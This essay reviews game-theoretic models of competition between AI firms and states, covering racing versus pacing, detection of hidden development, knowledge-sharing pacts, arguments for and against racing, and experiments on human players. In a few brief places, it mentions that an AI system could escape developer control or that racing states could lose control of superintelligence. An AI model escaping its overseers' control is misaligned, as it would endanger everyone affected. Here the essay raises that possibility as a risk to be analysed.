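With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, one unit of progress multiplies a firm's own profit by about 7.4 and divides its rival's by about 2.7. A profit one unit of time away is worth 5 percent of the same profit today. The unit of time has no fixed length in months, so these numbers don't show how long anything would take in the real industry.

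Pacing here means that both firms move at speed *g*, exactly along the threshold. If two racing firms both slow to *g*, the growth rate of each one's profit falls by (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example. If only one firm slows, its growth rate falls by (1 − *g*)α, which is 1, because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. These two amounts are the cutoffs that determine what the firms will do. A hazard between them is large enough to make a joint slowdown worthwhile but too small to justify slowing alone.

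The actual hazard may change as a race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make endless racing, starting from the threshold, worth as much to a firm as it is under the changing hazard. If the actual hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, as in the example from here on, the effective hazard equals the actual hazard.

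The paper then examines two complete plans. Under the racing plan, both firms always race. Under the pacing plan, level firms move along the threshold, or pause until safety catches up if they are slightly above it. A firm that is behind races to draw level, and the leader chooses when to stop and wait for it. Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the racing plan is an equilibrium and level firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. From there up to (1 − *g*)α, both plans are equilibria. Above (1 − *g*)α, of the two plans, only pacing is an equilibrium.

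In the example, permanent pacing from the threshold is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/2.5, or 0.4 times a firm's current rate of profit. Permanent racing is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + hazard), which depends on the danger:

| Hazard | Both race for ever | Both pace for ever | Plans that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
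| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.4, the firms prefer to race, although racing has a one-in-three chance of ending in disaster within one unit of time and is certain to end that way eventually. A disaster costs them only their own future profits, which they discount heavily. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they also counted the losses to everyone else. Cooperation between firms may not be safe for others either. For some values outside this example, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

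### Why slowing down alone doesn't work

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if both paced, but the race is stable because neither gains by slowing down alone. Suppose firms A and B are level and B will race whatever happens. If A drops to speed *g*, B's system becomes the frontier. The danger is as great as before, but A falls behind, which cuts the value of its future profits from 0.345 to 0.256.

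A leader has more influence because it alone sets the frontier. Suppose A is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 units of capability. By moving at speed *g*, it removes the danger until B draws level 0.2 units of time later. If B then keeps racing and A joins in, A has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Fudenberg and Koh value this at 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately. If B would pace once it caught up, waiting would be worth about 0.37. So A's decision depends on what it expects B to do once they are level.

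A firm following the racing plan ignores a rival's commitment to caution, even a convincing one. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, rivals respond to a convincing commitment, and the slower race can leave all of them better off, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does, so always racing is no longer a sound plan. The race may still continue, because the three ranges describe only the two plans, and firms that are level still can't reduce the danger by acting alone. When Fudenberg and Koh add hidden research to the model and apply a less demanding test of equilibrium, mutual racing passes that test no matter how high the hazard is.

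It may also be too late to start pacing. Systems above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so a long wait for safety research exposes firms to danger without any growth to offset it. In the model, at a hazard of 0.9, evenly matched firms will pause only if safety research can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. This requires the frontier to be no more than 0.06 units above the threshold, and if it is higher, the firms race. A large lead can also prevent a pause. A leader on the threshold will wait for its rival only if its lead is less than about 0.29 units, the size at which it earns 2.4 times as much as the follower.

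### How long a cheat can stay hidden

In the analysis so far, each firm sees the other's speed immediately. But developers work on models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that new capability stays hidden for a fixed detection lag, *L*, and brings profit and danger only on release. Each firm paces until it sees that the other has raced, then races forever.

A cheat's released systems now pull ahead for *L* units of time while its rival is still pacing. By the time the rival responds, the cheat has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, and it keeps that lead because both firms are now at top speed. In the example, at a hazard of 0.9, the formula for the value of cheating comes to

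0.417 − 0.072 × exp(−2.4 × *L*).

Pacing is worth 0.400 to a firm, while the value of cheating depends on the lag before the other firm discovers it. With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as racing. It is worth 0.382 with a lag of 0.3 and 0.410 with a lag of 1. Cheating and pacing are worth the same at a lag of about 0.61, so pacing holds only if each firm can discover the other's racing within that time.

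Rivals have to detect cheating faster when the hazard is lower, because the punishment for cheating is a mutual race, which is then less of a deterrent. Pacing holds with a detection lag of up to about 0.35 at a hazard of 0.8, but only up to about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. At a hazard of 1 or more, it holds with any lag.

A firm can therefore benefit from letting outsiders see its unreleased models, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an evaluator in the company. However, they assume that a hidden model endangers nobody until its release, which is doubtful because a system could escape its developer's control while still inside the laboratory.

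*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that cannot restart once they stop, so neither can threaten to resume racing. It opens with a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that he would prefer a mutual slowdown but that an enforceable agreement is very hard to reach. In the model, only advancing the frontier is dangerous, and once the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the first to stop knows that its rival will follow, and in every equilibrium the race ends by a definite level of capability. If each learns that the other has stopped only after a very long delay, the first to stop falls behind permanently while the danger continues, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

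Faster news is not always better in this second model. Each firm would like to be the second to stop, and quick confirmation reduces what it loses by waiting for the other to go first. When detection is fast enough, the race ends, but it overshoots by an amount that depends on the average delay.

### Faster safety research and more patient firms

When safety research is faster, firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 to 0.4 and from 1 to 0.8. A hazard of 0.9 is then above both, so the racing plan is no longer an equilibrium.

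This works so well because the hazard in the example jumps to its maximum as soon as the frontier passes the threshold. If the hazard instead starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance past the threshold, faster safety research also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, which makes racing less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh show that in this case, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

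Patience can also favour pacing without giving firms that are already racing a way to reach that equilibrium. With a constant hazard, the discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs. Lowering *r* from 3 to 2 raises the value of pacing to 0.667 and the value of racing to 0.526, and both plans are still equilibria. It does, however, raise the longest detection lag at which pacing can be sustained from 0.61 to about 0.98. If the hazard grows during the race, patience favours pacing more strongly because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous stages.

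### A leader that pays in knowledge

The threat of renewed racing can also support a trade. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states competing for a transformative AI breakthrough that is an unknown number of discoveries away. Each discovery brings some benefit, but research by either state can cause accidents that hurt both. Under the pact they propose, the laggard stops its research into the dangerous technology. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the terms, both resume racing.

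The leader is then sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Fewer accidents happen because only one state is trying new things.

A bigger lead does not necessarily make such a pact easier. A laggard with no hope of winning has less reason to race, and may drop out by itself if ordinary discoveries are worth little. But if they are valuable enough, it will keep researching however far behind it is, and the leader must decide whether stopping it is worth the sacrifice. In one calculation, where research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each round and a tenth of discoveries turn out to be the breakthrough, the pact works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and with a gap of three, the leader is so likely to win anyway that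 it would stop sharing.

Higher stakes can make agreement easier. In that calculation, a state that loses the race loses 4 points per round. If it would lose only 1, no gap makes agreement possible, because the leader has too little to fear from a race to keep making the sacrifices that peace requires.

A leader might prefer to give a laggard money rather than knowledge in return for not racing, but money can fail in cases where knowledge would work. If the laggard takes cash and does no research, it falls further behind each year, until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this and will start racing before then. The leader can foresee that too, so the two never make a deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Money can still work if discoveries come so slowly that the laggard expects the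 payments to last a long time. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only money works.

The pact can survive poor monitoring. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but for some parameter values the cost and the risk of an accident outweigh its chance of winning. In another, the laggard cannot see what the leader discovers, so the leader shares one discovery at fixed intervals. But a leader with a run of bad luck may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

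Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to other states. Countries without such weapons objected that they would get nothing in return, and several were thought capable of building a bomb within a decade. The final 1968 text promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

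The treaty only partly supports the model. Alliances with nuclear powers also gave many states a reason to forgo nuclear weapons, and at least one historian denies that the treaty was a trade of this kind. Stafford and Trager also cite evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons. With AI, it may be even harder to share useful technology without sharing dangerous technology. In Stafford and Trager's model, every discovery the laggard receives brings it closer to the breakthrough, so if the pact collapses late, the race resumes with both sides close to it.

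### An intermediary that charges for deals

The preprint *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes an intermediary with no power to compel anyone. It would pair AI laboratories that could gain from sharing compute, data or research results, charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on alignment research. "Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to others.

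Suppose a deal would bring two laboratories 100 points between them, but finding the right assets to share, drawing up contracts and checking compliance would cost them 110. They won't make the deal on their own. If an intermediary can do this work at negligible cost and charges 20, each laboratory gains 40. Once they have met, the two might do their next deal privately and save 10 points each, but the intermediary would then exclude them from later deals. If they expect one deal a year and value next year's points at 90 percent of this year's, those later deals are worth 360 points to each, so bypassing the intermediary to save 10 would leave them worse off.

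The deals speed up AI development, so the fee has to cover the extra danger they create. But if a deal adds 200 points of expected harm and gains a laboratory only 100, the correct fee is 200 and the laboratory will not pay it. The intermediary would do no harm and raise no money. A lower fee would attract business by subsidising the AI race. Kapelko acknowledges that nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm.

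The proposal also depends on which research the money funds. Some alignment research also makes AI systems more capable. Kapelko shows that if too large a share of the funded work has this effect, no number of deals can make safety advance faster than capability. Under a stricter way of adding up safety over time, a very large number of deals backfires if any of the funded work increases capability. The intermediary would have to measure how much each project increases capability before paying for it, and researchers have not settled how to do that.

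### More players, newcomers and unequal fear

All three arrangements are easiest to sustain between two parties. With a grim trigger, cheating by one firm or a false alarm sends every firm back to racing, including those that kept their word. If each firm has a 5 percent chance per year of being wrongly believed to have cheated, a truce between two firms has about a 10 percent chance of a false alarm each year, and a truce between six has about a 26 percent chance. More forgiving punishments would help but would deter less. However, Fudenberg and Koh show that the limit on the race in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms if each sees immediately when another stops, because each firm that stops prompts the next to stop.

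Stafford and Trager model only two states and leave larger groups to later work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that a group of leaders could trade with a group of laggards. Such a trade would be difficult among several developers that are almost level, because none of them would accept the laggard's role. Kapelko's intermediary can serve any number of laboratories, but its threat to exclude a laboratory is strongest in a small group, where each member expects to need the others again.

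Pacing also makes it easier for newcomers to catch up. In the example, a firm one unit behind catches two pacing firms in two units of time, whereas it would never catch them if they raced. It adds no danger while it is behind, since only the frontier creates danger, but once it catches up it must join the truce or break it. A newcomer does more damage to the knowledge-sharing pact, because the leader joins in exchange for a guarantee of coming first, which an outsider can take away. The intermediary has no leverage over a developer rich enough to need no partners. Kapelko concedes that government programmes could ignore it, and that export controls already rule out most deals between American and Chinese laboratories.

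Differences in how much rivals fear disaster weaken the intermediary arrangement least. A laboratory that dismisses the danger will still pay the fee if the deal is worth more to it than the fee. But laboratories would vote on the fee, and the sceptical ones would have a strong incentive to vote for a low one. The pact also offers rewards that don't depend on fear, such as free technology for the laggard and certain victory for the leader. But it appeals less to a leader that doesn't mind the accidents a racing laggard would cause.

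The threat of renewed racing works least well. Suppose in the example that firm A believes the hazard is 0.9 and firm B believes it is 0.4. B values racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.400, so the threat of a mutual race doesn't deter it. A's best reply to a rival that always races is to race as well, so B's lower estimate of the hazard leads both firms to race.

Two firms that are both willing to stop can still race to disaster if each suspects that the other will never stop, whatever it sees. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models this suspicion. If it is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is weak, the two firms are very unlikely to race for ever. If it is moderate, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria.

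## Is racing in a state's own interest?

The truces described so far hold because a side that breaks one would lose the benefits of cooperation in later rounds. A government that expects one side to win permanently doesn't expect later rounds, and the argument for racing rests on this expectation. The argument has three premises: the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, that state could control what it built, and its rival will not stop. If all three are true, a state that wants to survive has to build superintelligence first.

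### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes an influential case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He illustrates the value of a technological lead with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq's army was the fourth largest in the world and roughly matched the American-led coalition in numbers, but the coalition's technology was decades ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000.

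Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive. If AI systems rapidly improved themselves, a few months might be enough. He thinks even nuclear weapons would not protect the state that fell behind, because better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

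He does not assume that control will be easy. In his view, the winner might have to stop for six months at a critical moment to make its systems safe, and only a state with a comfortable lead could do that without being overtaken.

Aschenbrenner argues that China can make adequate chips, builds power stations far faster than the United States, and could steal the algorithms it lacks. He considers a treaty fanciful because a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also understand that falling months behind could mean staying behind forever. The more it fears AI, the more tempted it will be to break out of the treaty. He especially fears a Chinese victory because a dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would never have to face a coup or a revolt.

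Hunter Ash, a later defender of racing, argues that superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, doesn't lead to mutually assured destruction, because the loser can't build its own in time to retaliate. The 2026 post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him in order to disagree. Other defenders argue that slowing down adds little safety, since researchers learn most about controlling powerful systems by working on them, and the systems can do some of that research themselves. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note.

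Sarah Kreps, by contrast, argues in "Racing toward clarity", her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that faster development of AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable. According to Perry World House (2025), the University of Pennsylvania centre that commissioned the volume with the research organisation RAND, the contributors consider whether the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself. If it is, a state has some reason to shorten that period.

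### What else follows from a decisive prize

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would be decisive. For that to be true, they reason, the advance must be sudden, because a gradual one would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, and it must defeat nuclear deterrence. They argue that these conditions expose the racing state to three dangers.

The first danger is war, because a nuclear power that saw its deterrent about to become worthless would have reason to attack the data centres responsible before the work was finished. The racing state might avoid an attack if its rival didn't understand the stakes, but then the rival wouldn't be racing. It might try to hide the project, but one this large is very hard to hide. Or the rival might not attack because it expected to win, but that would mean the race was close and neither state had time to spare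 for safety. A rival that can steal the research by spying will keep up, but securing the research against theft gives the rival more reason to attack.

The second danger is losing control of the system. A sudden leap in capability gives researchers the least time to adapt their methods, and a system that can defeat any army is the most dangerous kind to lose control of. The third is tyranny at home, because the few people who command such a system would have the same advantage over their own country's legislature and courts as over foreign armies.

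With these dangers included, Katzke and Futerman consider the race a trust dilemma. In their illustrative table, if the column player's payoff is read first, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state then does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even imperfect inspections could sustain an agreement. This result depends heavily on the low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, the state would need to see more than a 50 percent chance that its rival will hold back, and at 11 the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

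The three dangers don't lower that value equally. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, though they think either might if it saw the other's systems rapidly improving themselves. Tyranny at home endangers citizens, but the leaders who choose to race may expect to be in command. Of the three, only loss of control threatens everyone, including those leaders.

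Even that may not be enough. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build one. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, so it builds. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

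A different view of which outcome is worse would also change the answer. Suppose the Chinese system also had a 10 percent chance of escaping control. Leaving aside anything the United States might gain by winning, it should hold back if it thinks losing control is more than about 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. People have disagreed about this kind of comparison before. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" treated defeat as worse than destruction. When physicist Arthur Compton discussed the chance that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

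### How far the payoffs have to move

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing usually have in mind and change two of its payoffs. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state.

| Outcome | Case for racing | After adding the dangers | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
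| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a mutual race because it could end badly in several independent ways. Solving alignment would not stop somebody from misusing an obedient system, prevent a pre-emptive war, or keep people from gradually handing all their decisions to machines. Laws and institutions that might help take time to develop, and a race takes that time away. They also respond to the claim that safety research needs powerful systems. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, and a test that reveals a danger is of little use to a developer that would lose the race if it stopped.

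Rendall and colleagues lower the value of racing alone because coming first may not be decisive. A state at the thirtieth level of capability might dominate one at the fifteenth, but not one at the twenty-ninth. Rivals can also stay close by stealing models or by training their own on the leader's outputs, and military strength still depends partly on producing large numbers of weapons. A self-improving AI might open a wide gap, but the faster it improved, the less likely its owner would be to keep control of it. They also report that James Fearon, who contributed a chapter to the same volume as Kreps, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence.

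Neither change makes restraint better than racing. The first leaves a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is still better whatever the rival does. After the second, racing and restraint are equally good against a rival that holds back, but racing is still better against a rival that races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back therefore does better by racing. If racing alone were worth 2, restraint would be the better choice for a state at least slightly more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back.

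Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore also rely on the claim that a state's choice affects its rival's. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race regardless, but they consider that case unrealistic. In 2025, they argued that states did not appear to be racing, since governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers moved freely between countries, and anyone could download many leading models. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found no clear public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. They added that Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government fully committed to racing would be unlikely to do.

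Public behaviour is imperfect evidence, and Aschenbrenner's claim was about what China would do once it understood the stakes. But if China is not yet racing, an American race could turn it into the rival that advocates of racing fear.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models the disagreement more simply, as a choice by two states between a normal and an accelerated programme. If the benefit of coming first exceeds the perceived risk of acceleration, both are likely to accelerate. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that risks accumulating over time could create conditions for cooperation.

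### Four situations for a leader and a laggard

Roussel and colleagues work out how costly a disaster must be before a state prefers to pause. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, is what a state loses if its rival wins safely, like enmity in the 2013 model.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is the harm from a disaster, compared with the value of a safe win.
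- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck matters.

Each state values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − W, and a disaster at −C. If both race or both pause, the leader's chance of winning follows the formula of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where Δ is the lead and 1/σ is the decisiveness of the race. A state that races gains 0.15 units of capability on one that pauses, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster.

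If two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 both pause, each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. Racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning to 82 percent. If C is 1, racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57, so the state races. If C is 2, the states are in a trust dilemma. Racing alone is then worth only 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.30), or 0.45, so a state does better to pause if its rival pauses. But if the rival races, racing too is worth 0.125 and pausing is worth −0.06, so the state does better to race.

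In general, let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state prefers to pause alongside a paused rival if

C > (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × *q* − 1

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

C > (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × *q* − 1.

The laggard faces the larger *q*, so it needs a greater fear of disaster than the leader does before it will pause. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these outcomes:

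| C | Level states | Leader ahead by 0.1 | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Trust dilemma | Both race | Only the leader pauses |
| 3 | Trust dilemma | Trust dilemma | Only the leader pauses |
| 4 | Trust dilemma | Trust dilemma | Both pause |
| 6 | Trust dilemma | Both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

A small lead can turn a trust dilemma into a race, because the laggard no longer wants to pause even if the leader does. This happens when C is 2, for example. With a larger lead, the leader can risk pausing whatever the laggard does. The laggard then races to overtake it, a situation Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, unless C is above about 3.6.

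A smaller prize also favours restraint. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, level states can sustain a mutual pause once C passes 0.8 instead of 1.6, and each will pause whatever the other does once C passes 5.9 instead of 8.9. Greater uncertainty has a stronger effect. If σ doubles to 0.2 while W stays at 1, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing alone now raises a state's chance of winning to only 68 percent. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as partly reflecting doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But their formulas assume that somebody always builds it, so σ affects only who does.

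In this model, somebody builds superintelligence even if both states pause. A pause is therefore a period of complete caution on the way to superintelligence, closer to pacing than to the open-ended prohibition that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2025. The result doesn't show that states would give up the technology.

### What the model holds fixed

The 15 percent figure is a compromise between survey results. Typical estimates of the risk of human extinction are around 5 percent, but 38 to 51 percent of researchers in one large survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes that bad. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 percent. These estimates cover advanced AI in general, whereas the figure in the model should be the extra risk that comes from racing. The model also assumes that a state that pauses runs no risk.

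The result depends heavily on the assumed risk. If racing brought the same gain in speed with only a 5 percent risk, level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 would need C to be above 6.8, instead of 1.6, to sustain a mutual pause. At a 30 percent risk, they would need C to be above only 0.3. But Roussel and colleagues use a single number for both the danger of racing and the speed it brings, so raising the risk to 30 percent also doubles the gain in speed. A mutual pause then becomes possible once C passes 0.6, but a mutual race remains stable until C reaches about 21.

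Allowing only two choices also makes a pause look more secure than it is. When C is 2, neither of two evenly matched states wants to abandon a joint pause by accepting a 15 percent risk. But if one could accept a 5 percent risk for a third of the extra speed, its chance of winning would rise to 62 percent and its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.53. The pause would then break down through small cuts to safety, as in the 2013 model. C would have to be at least 4 to rule out even the smallest cut. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a third option, continuing with more attention to safety, could change their results.

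Governments also have choices outside this range. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States strengthen its AI infrastructure and its ability to counter AI-enabled attacks, so that it could survive however the technology developed, rather than try to win or restrict the pace of progress. If that worked, falling behind would do less harm, and W would be smaller.

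Roussel and colleagues include only two players in their game because chips and talent are concentrated in the United States and China. They expect that more players would make a pause harder. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects could have afforded to compete at the frontier, but more may be able to as the necessary computing gets cheaper. Neither state is a single decision-maker. An American president faces an election every four years, and companies that would profit from a race lobby for it. The game also ends when the first state succeeds, although the loser could go on to build an unsafe system.

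### Beliefs that the two sides may not share

Roussel and colleagues think that whether racing is in a state's interest depends on how bad its government believes a disaster would be, and they argue that governments' estimates are rising. They point to warnings by scientists, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. In polls by the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe.

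This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show how governments compare a disaster with a rival's victory. The polls also aren't evidence of opinion in China. American policy hasn't moved steadily in one direction either. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. In September 2026 the president declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

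Better evidence about AI can encourage racing as well as restraint. C is the harm from a disaster divided by the value of winning, so it falls when winning seems more valuable. Suppose a breakthrough convinces two evenly matched governments that winning is worth twice as much as they had thought, but doesn't change their view of a disaster. C falls from 2 to 1, and a trust dilemma becomes a race. If the breakthrough also makes a disaster seem four times as bad, C rises to 4 and a mutual pause remains possible. Aschenbrenner expects the first reaction, and Katzke and Futerman expect something closer to the second.

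The two governments may also react differently, and the less fearful one can draw the other into a race, as with the two firms that disagreed about the hazard. If two states are evenly matched, and one puts C at 5 and the other puts it at 1, both race.

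## How do people and AI models behave when they play the race as a game?

In practice, people often copy whatever seems to work for others, whereas the rivals in the models described so far work out which choice benefits them most and make it. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) builds a race model around copying, and researchers later had people, and then AI models, play a similar race.

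### Copying whoever does best

In this model, 100 developers meet in pairs and race through a fixed number of steps. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a small cost for its precautions. An unsafe developer doesn't pay this cost and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but with probability *p* it has a setback and loses everything it has earned. Both earn income along the way, and the first to finish wins a prize. Each developer follows one of three strategies: always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safe and then copy its rival's last move. Developers tend to switch to the strategy of one that is earning more.

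In a short race, the prize is so much larger than the income that it alone decides which strategy pays. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and half the developers are unsafe. A safe developer splits the prize with a safe rival and loses to an unsafe one, so it averages 1/4. An unsafe developer beats a safe rival and splits the prize with an unsafe one, so it averages 3/4. It also finishes sooner, which multiplies its earnings per unit of time by *s*, and it keeps them with probability 1 − *p*. Safety tends to spread if 1/4 is more than 3/4 × *s* × (1 − *p*), which means

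*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If all developers make the same choice, each averages 1/2 when they are safe and 1/2 × *s* × (1 − *p*) when they are unsafe. As a group, they therefore do better by being safe if

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Han and colleagues model a race in which unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. All developers would gain from safety once the risk of a setback passes 33 percent, but safety spreads without regulation only above 78 percent. Between those figures, developers copy their more successful rivals and all end up worse off than if they had been safe, so Han and colleagues recommend regulation in this range. The range widens as the number of competitors grows, because one unsafe developer can beat a whole group of safe ones.

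In a long race, income along the way matters more than the distant prize. Developers that copy their rival's last move do well here, because an unsafe rival can exploit them for only one round. With the paper's figures and no monitoring, safe behavior spreads once the risk passes 25 percent, although at any risk below 50 percent developers would earn more if they were all unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators may sometimes need to encourage risk-taking in long races.

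That advice is doubtful. Their formulas leave out the risk of a setback for a developer that copies an unsafe rival. Including this risk would raise the 25 percent figure to 50, and without monitoring, the conflict would then disappear. The formulas also measure welfare by what the developers earn, which leaves out everyone else a disaster might harm. The result for short races doesn't depend on the missing risk. In an article for a general audience, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) wrote that the races due to end soonest will be the most important to regulate.

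### 340 people race in pairs

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, the lead author of the 2019 model, tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each player ran an imaginary company that competed with one other player's. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between a safe move and an unsafe one. The safe move took them forward one step, while the unsafe move took them forward 1.5 steps and earned more in that round. The race had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players won 50 each.

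Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of their moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. If the maximum was 60 percent, a winner who had made six unsafe moves in nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

The maximum risk made a large difference to what players could expect to earn, but a much smaller difference to what they did:

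| Maximum risk | Expected units each if both are always safe | Expected units each if both are always unsafe | Unsafe moves people made after the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Before collecting data, the researchers registered a plan to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups, and they found no clear difference. They added the 10 percent group after the first players behaved differently from what the researchers' model predicted. The higher rate of unsafe play in that group is weak evidence that people respond to risk, because the groups also differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69 percent of players in the 10 percent group and 23 percent in the 60 percent group. Players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict unsafe play.

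Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. In the clearest one, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had just played unsafe as after a safe move, enough to raise a 45 percent chance to 66 percent. But the link was much weaker, and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, in the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

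The evidence that players who fall behind make more unsafe moves is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe moves, the one further ahead was less likely to make an unsafe move next, but this result is barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounts for each player's first move. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another. Players who began with an unsafe move tended to make more of them later, but this link is weak once the analysis includes the rival's last move and the players' positions. Because each move influences the next, the researchers warn against treating any of these patterns as cause and effect.

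### Small stakes and a risk that only winners face

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made people reckless. That would take a comparison with people who made the same choices without one.

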